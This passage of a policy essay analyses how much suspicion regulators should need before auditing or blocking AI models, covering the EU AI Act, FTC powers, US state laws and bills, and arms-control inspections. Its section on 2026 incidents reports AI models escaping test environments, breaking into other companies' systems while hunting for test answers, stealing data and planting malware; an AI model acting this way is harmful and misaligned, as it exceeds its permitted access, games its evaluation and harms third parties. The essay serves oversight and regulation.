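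The same rule gives the wrong answer for routine audits. Only 0.4% of the claims in the lottery are false, so a regulator following the rule would stop these audits and save 36 units. A liar's chance of detection would then fall to 5%, and developers would gain 5 units on average by lying. They would start lying, and auditors would return only once 1% of the claims without a tip were false. By then the total loss would be about 1,000 units, compared with about 270 under the combined policy. The regulator should base the routine audit rate on what developers stand to gain and lose by lying, and should not cut it when auditors find nothing.

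## How much suspicion existing and proposed rules require

A regulator can combine routine audits with audits after a tip only if the law allows both. Some laws let officials check everyone, some require grounds for suspicion, and others require proof. A law may also set a low standard for examining a developer and a higher one for blocking its model, an approach the break-even calculation supports. In the running example, an audit that catches 60% of false claims is worthwhile once the chance of a false claim reaches 3.3%, while blocking without an audit is better only above 30.5%.

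Legal standards rarely come with numbers, but judges have estimated them. In a survey of American federal judges that the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982, the average judge put "reasonable suspicion", the standard for a brief police stop, at around 30%, and "probable cause", the standard for a search warrant, at around 45%. A law that required 30% suspicion before any audit would rule out nearly all the useful ones, because the regulator could not audit below 30% and would do better to block above 30.5%.

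### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2026. *Article 92* of the Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check that the developer is following the rules, if the information the office has already requested is "insufficient". The office can also evaluate a model "to investigate systemic risks", which are roughly those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Neither ground requires officials to believe that the developer has made a false claim, and an incomplete answer to an information request is enough for the first.

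A panel of outside experts can also prompt an evaluation by sending the office a "qualified alert". Under *Article 90* in the European Commission's text, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission has recruited 60 experts, including Miles Brundage and several people who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel, or 31 votes, for an alert. A request for information from a developer needs only a third, or 20 votes.

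The majority rule sets how many experts must be worried, but no minimum level of worry. Suppose 25 of the 60 see a 20% chance that a safety claim is false, the other 35 see a 0.5% chance, and each would vote for an alert if they thought the chance was at least 1%. The average estimate is 8.6%, far above 1%, but the alert falls six votes short. The 25 could still ask for information, and the AI Office could still evaluate the model, because it doesn't need an alert to act.

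These audits could go much deeper than voluntary ones. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to demand source code, model weights and "all levels of access granted to employees". Officials can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot see which tests they run. That should raise the detection rate, but few people are available to do the work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit responsible for evaluations. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contract they had with a developer in the previous 12 months. That could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, who learned by working with developers.

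The standard for intervening is higher in at least one respect. *Article 93* in the European Commission's text allows the Commission to request measures that reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It also allows the Commission to restrict or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", but doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings and without first requiring an audit. The 2026 regulation requires an urgent risk of serious damage and "a prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach. This fits the earlier result that blocking on suspicion can be better than an imperfect audit when a false claim would be extremely harmful. But the finding has to concern a breach of the Act, so the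 Commission could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer has broken no rule.

### What American law already allows

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, needs even less suspicion to demand documents. Under the FTC Act, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, if it has "reason to believe" that the recipient may have information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. It does not have to suspect the recipient of that practice.

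Courts rarely block an agency's demand for information. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and then demanded reports showing that they had complied. The Supreme Court held that an agency can investigate on mere suspicion, or "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. A judge checks that the demand falls within the agency's authority, is specific enough and seeks relevant information. An FTC official who saw only a 1% chance that a developer's safety claim was false could meet that test.

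The FTC's power is more limited in other ways. It covers documents, written answers and testimony, which can help show what a company knew but may not show what a model can do. The false claim must also amount to an unfair or deceptive practice, which is easier to argue about an advertisement than about a confidential report on a model the company uses only internally. The FTC can bring a case only if it has reason to believe the company broke the law, and it must prove the violation to win.

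In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the US Supreme Court required workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant if a business refused them entry. They can get one with specific evidence of a violation, or by showing that they chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. Congress could probably rely on the same reasoning to authorise routine AI audits by lottery alongside audits based on suspicion.

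The leading state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not require an outside audit. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required one every year without any suspicion. SB 53 also protects employees who report a serious danger if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it exists. An employee therefore needs some evidence to count on the law's protection, although the FTC could demand the same documents with almost none.

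SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. For example, it covers loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. A model that escaped a test and broke into a company's computers without hurting anyone might not count under that heading.

New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The amended law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Like SB 53, it relies mainly on what developers report about themselves.

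President Trump issued an executive order in June 2026 for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The framework requires no suspicion, but a developer can decline. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell how strong the government's evidence must be before it holds back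 a model.

### The bills in Congress

Three proposals would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None was law as of December 4. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

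Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private verifiers would check whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this approach. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

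Anthropic circulated a fourth proposal, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that evaluators under the proposal would not need a licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

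| Rule | What officials need before examining a developer | What they need before blocking a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | "Necessary and appropriate"; in an emergency, a first-sight finding of a breach | In force |
| FTC Act | Reason to believe the recipient has relevant information | No power to license models; must prove a violation to win a case | In force |
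| California's SB 53 | No audit power; developers report | No power to block | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Mainly developers' own reports | No approval requirement | Due in January 2027 |
| June 2026 executive order | The developer's agreement | Order disclaims licensing; officials have used other powers | In effect |
| FRONTIER Act | No suspicion | A dangerous model | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | No suspicion | No suspicion; release needs approval | Bill |
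| SAFE AI Act | No suspicion | A dangerous model | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluation by unlicensed evaluators | Imminent catastrophic risk, shown to a court | Draft under revision |

The proposals differ most in whether a model can be sold while nobody knows if a claim about it is true. Under the MONITOR Act, the model stays off the market until the developer wins approval, whereas under Anthropic's draft the developer can keep selling it until the government wins in court.

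Suppose the evidence leaves a 10% chance that a safety claim is false. With the running example's figures (V = 100 and F = 20), blocking the model loses 8 units more on average than accepting the claim, so requiring approval would be a mistake unless it led to a quick audit. If V is 1,000, blocking saves 82 units on average, and leaving the model on sale would be the mistake. Requiring approval therefore makes more sense for a few very dangerous models than for the whole industry.

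Anthropic's standard looks too strict for the most dangerous models. American civil courts usually require a probability above 50%, but when V is 100, blocking is better than accepting once the probability of a bluff exceeds 16.7%. When V is 1,000, the threshold falls to about 2%. Waiting until a catastrophe is imminent also leaves less time to prevent it. However, the standard would strongly protect developers against officials who misuse the power to block, which is a real concern when the government doesn't publish its reasons.

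### Two investigations after models escaped

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Freedman and Hadfield write that the models used a previously unknown software flaw and were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had hacked three other companies months before without anyone noticing at the time. This happened because a contractor had put a test environment online by mistake. The models stole data from one of the companies and planted malware at another.

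Others had similar problems. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a Google test, partly by guessing login details. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential incidents.

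On October 14, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make executives testify.

The AI Office began with voluntary documents, judged them insufficient, and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

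The Commission may find that it lacks jurisdiction. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption may help Anthropic more than OpenAI, since one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was already public.

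### Probability, incident or politics

Neither authority has published an estimate of the probability that a safety claim was false, so the evidence for what prompted them to act is indirect. In Europe, the incidents are the most likely explanation, because the requests came after them and concerned containment. The Commission's scientific panel also held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control. However, the Commission's enforcement powers began only on August 2, so it could not have compelled an answer before OpenAI's disclosure in July even if it had been suspicious.

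The American case is harder to explain. Walker reports that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also dates it to the summer. If these reports are right, the disclosure can't have started the investigation, though it may have influenced the later subpoenas.

Politics probably mattered too. Curi describes the investigation as one of several steps the administration has taken to show it is firm with AI companies. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had accused AI firms of frightening the public to win regulations that would keep out smaller competitors. An official who believes this might investigate companies for exaggerating AI's danger rather than its safety. The low standard in *Morton Salt* allows an investigation in either case, so it helps both a regulator that suspects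 a company and one that wants to put pressure on it.

A break-even rule would probably have justified checking test environments before July. Suppose an auditor had put the chance at 5% that a developer was wrong to claim its tests could not reach outside systems. That estimate would have been reasonable, because companies can overlook this kind of fault for months, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. Suppose also that an audit cost $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range for a limited one, and caught 60% of such errors. Ignoring false alarms, catching the error would have had to avert an expected loss of $20 million for the audit to break even. If the chance of error had been 0.5%, the figure would have been $200 million.

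Nobody has published a full estimate of what the break-ins cost, and 5% is easy to choose in hindsight. But the calculation should also include the harm the same fault could have done with a more capable model. Checking five leading developers would have cost $3 million in total. A method for checking them existed, since Anthropic found its own break-ins by searching its records.

Once the developers had disclosed the incidents, investigators had much less to gain from asking whether the models had escaped. A good investigator would check the claims still in doubt, such as whether there had been other escapes and whether the repairs worked, and would also examine developers that had reported nothing. Constantin writes that the Commission's first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so the Commission seems to have looked beyond the two companies in the news.

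That wider approach also avoids punishing companies for disclosing break-ins. Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public knew about the break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. If only companies that disclose break-ins face investigation, the next company to find an old one in its records will have a reason to keep quiet.

### Inspections that countries hardly ever request

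Arms-control treaties show that a strong legal right to inspect can go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member country can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members, or 31, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope.

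In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 28 years, no country requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States formally accused both Russia and Iran of violating the convention during that time. Meanwhile, inspectors made more than 200 routine visits to chemical plants in a typical year.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can carry out special inspections under its standard agreement with countries that have no nuclear weapons. The agreement allows one when the agency's information is "not adequate" for it to do its job. That wording is very close to "insufficient" in the AI Act, and neither standard requires proof of cheating.

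Romania's new government invited a special inspection in 1992 to reveal what the Ceaușescu regime had hidden. The following year, the IAEA demanded one in North Korea, where samples gave it good grounds to suspect that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused access to two sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA did not get the inspection, and its demand led to an international crisis. Later, the IAEA pressed Syria for years for access to a suspected reactor site without formally demanding a special inspection.

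One explanation is that requesting an inspection amounts to a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused looks innocent, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. The accuser may also have to reveal its intelligence sources, and the accused may retaliate with its own accusation.

This political cost can greatly raise the break-even probability. Suppose a wrong accusation costs the accuser A units, on top of the cost of the inspection. With a perfect inspection, the break-even probability becomes (K + A) / (V + A). If A is 50 in the running example, it rises from 1% to 34%. A country that sees a 20% chance of a violation will then not inspect, even though the inspection would be well worth its direct cost.

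Disuse can make the problem worse. The first challenge inspection in decades would attract far more attention than the tenth in a year, so A grows as countries wait. The threat of an inspection may also have deterred violations and left little need for inspections, but this can't be the whole explanation, given how often governments have accused one another of cheating.

The IAEA partly solved this problem in 1997 by introducing the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it give inspectors wider access at short notice, so the agency can check a site for undeclared material without accusing anyone. It now makes more than a hundred of these checks in a typical year.

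AI regulators could learn from this. A developer can't leave a treaty, but it can delay a release in Europe, lobby against the regulator or stop sharing information voluntarily. If the AI Office evaluates a model only after a scandal or an alert, every evaluation will look like an accusation, and officials may hesitate to order one. Evaluating models regularly would make each evaluation less dramatic. The regulator could also include developers it suspects in its routine checks, though this would be difficult with a fully public lottery, because anyone could see which audits had not come from the draw.

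### Should the law contain a number?

The phrase "reason to suspect" is open to interpretation. Two officials who both see a 5% chance that a claim is false could reach opposite decisions if one takes the phrase to mean a threshold of 1% and the other 30%. A number in the law would make their decisions more consistent. It would also require them to record an estimate, which would make it harder to open an investigation for political reasons or ignore a warning because the company was popular. Others could then check whether claims that officials rated 5% likely to be false turned out false about 5% of the time.

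That check would take many years because there are few developers, and together they make too few major claims to produce more than a handful of false ones. Officials could be badly wrong for a decade before anyone could prove it from the record.

The right number would also be hard to choose. In the earlier example of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the threshold for the same audit can be 0.006% or 6%, depending on how likely the disaster is. A legislature that wrote 1% into law would ignore this uncertainty and apply one number to both billing advice and biological weapons, which need very different thresholds.

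Developers could exploit a published threshold if they knew the formula the regulator used to estimate p. They could improve whatever the formula measured without making their claims more reliable. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores each tax return on how likely an audit is to change the tax due, and uses the scores to help choose which returns to examine. It keeps the formula secret to prevent this kind of gaming, but the secrecy also prevents the public from seeing whether the regulator is consistent.

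The most serious objection to a numerical threshold for audits is that companies would contest p in court. Under *Morton Salt*, a company can't defeat a subpoena by showing that a violation is unlikely. But if the law required a 1% probability, the company could hire experts to testify that the true figure was 0.8%. Even if it lost, it would delay the audit. Such lawsuits would also make audits more expensive, which raises the break-even probability, so a threshold set without counting that expense would be too low.

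Blocking is different because a developer that loses the right to sell a model will probably sue whether or not the rule sets a numerical threshold. With a threshold, the court would at least have a specific question to decide, but it would still have to estimate p from evidence on which experts often disagree.

Aviation offers a reasonable compromise. American rules for large aircraft require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". The regulator interprets this in guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour, and can revise that guidance without a new law. Aircraft engineers have far better data on component failures than AI auditors have on false claims, so guidance for AI should give ranges instead of single figures. An official who turned down an audit could record a range for each of p, K and V, and the reason for the decision, for an inspector general or a legislative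 committee to review.

Legislators can also require audits after specific events, which avoids having to estimate p. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic audits with reviews after major changes, such as new releases and serious incidents, and with automated monitoring in between. A company can argue for months about whether the chance of a false claim is 0.8% or 1%, but it is much harder to deny that it has released a new model or that one of its models has broken into another company's computer systems.
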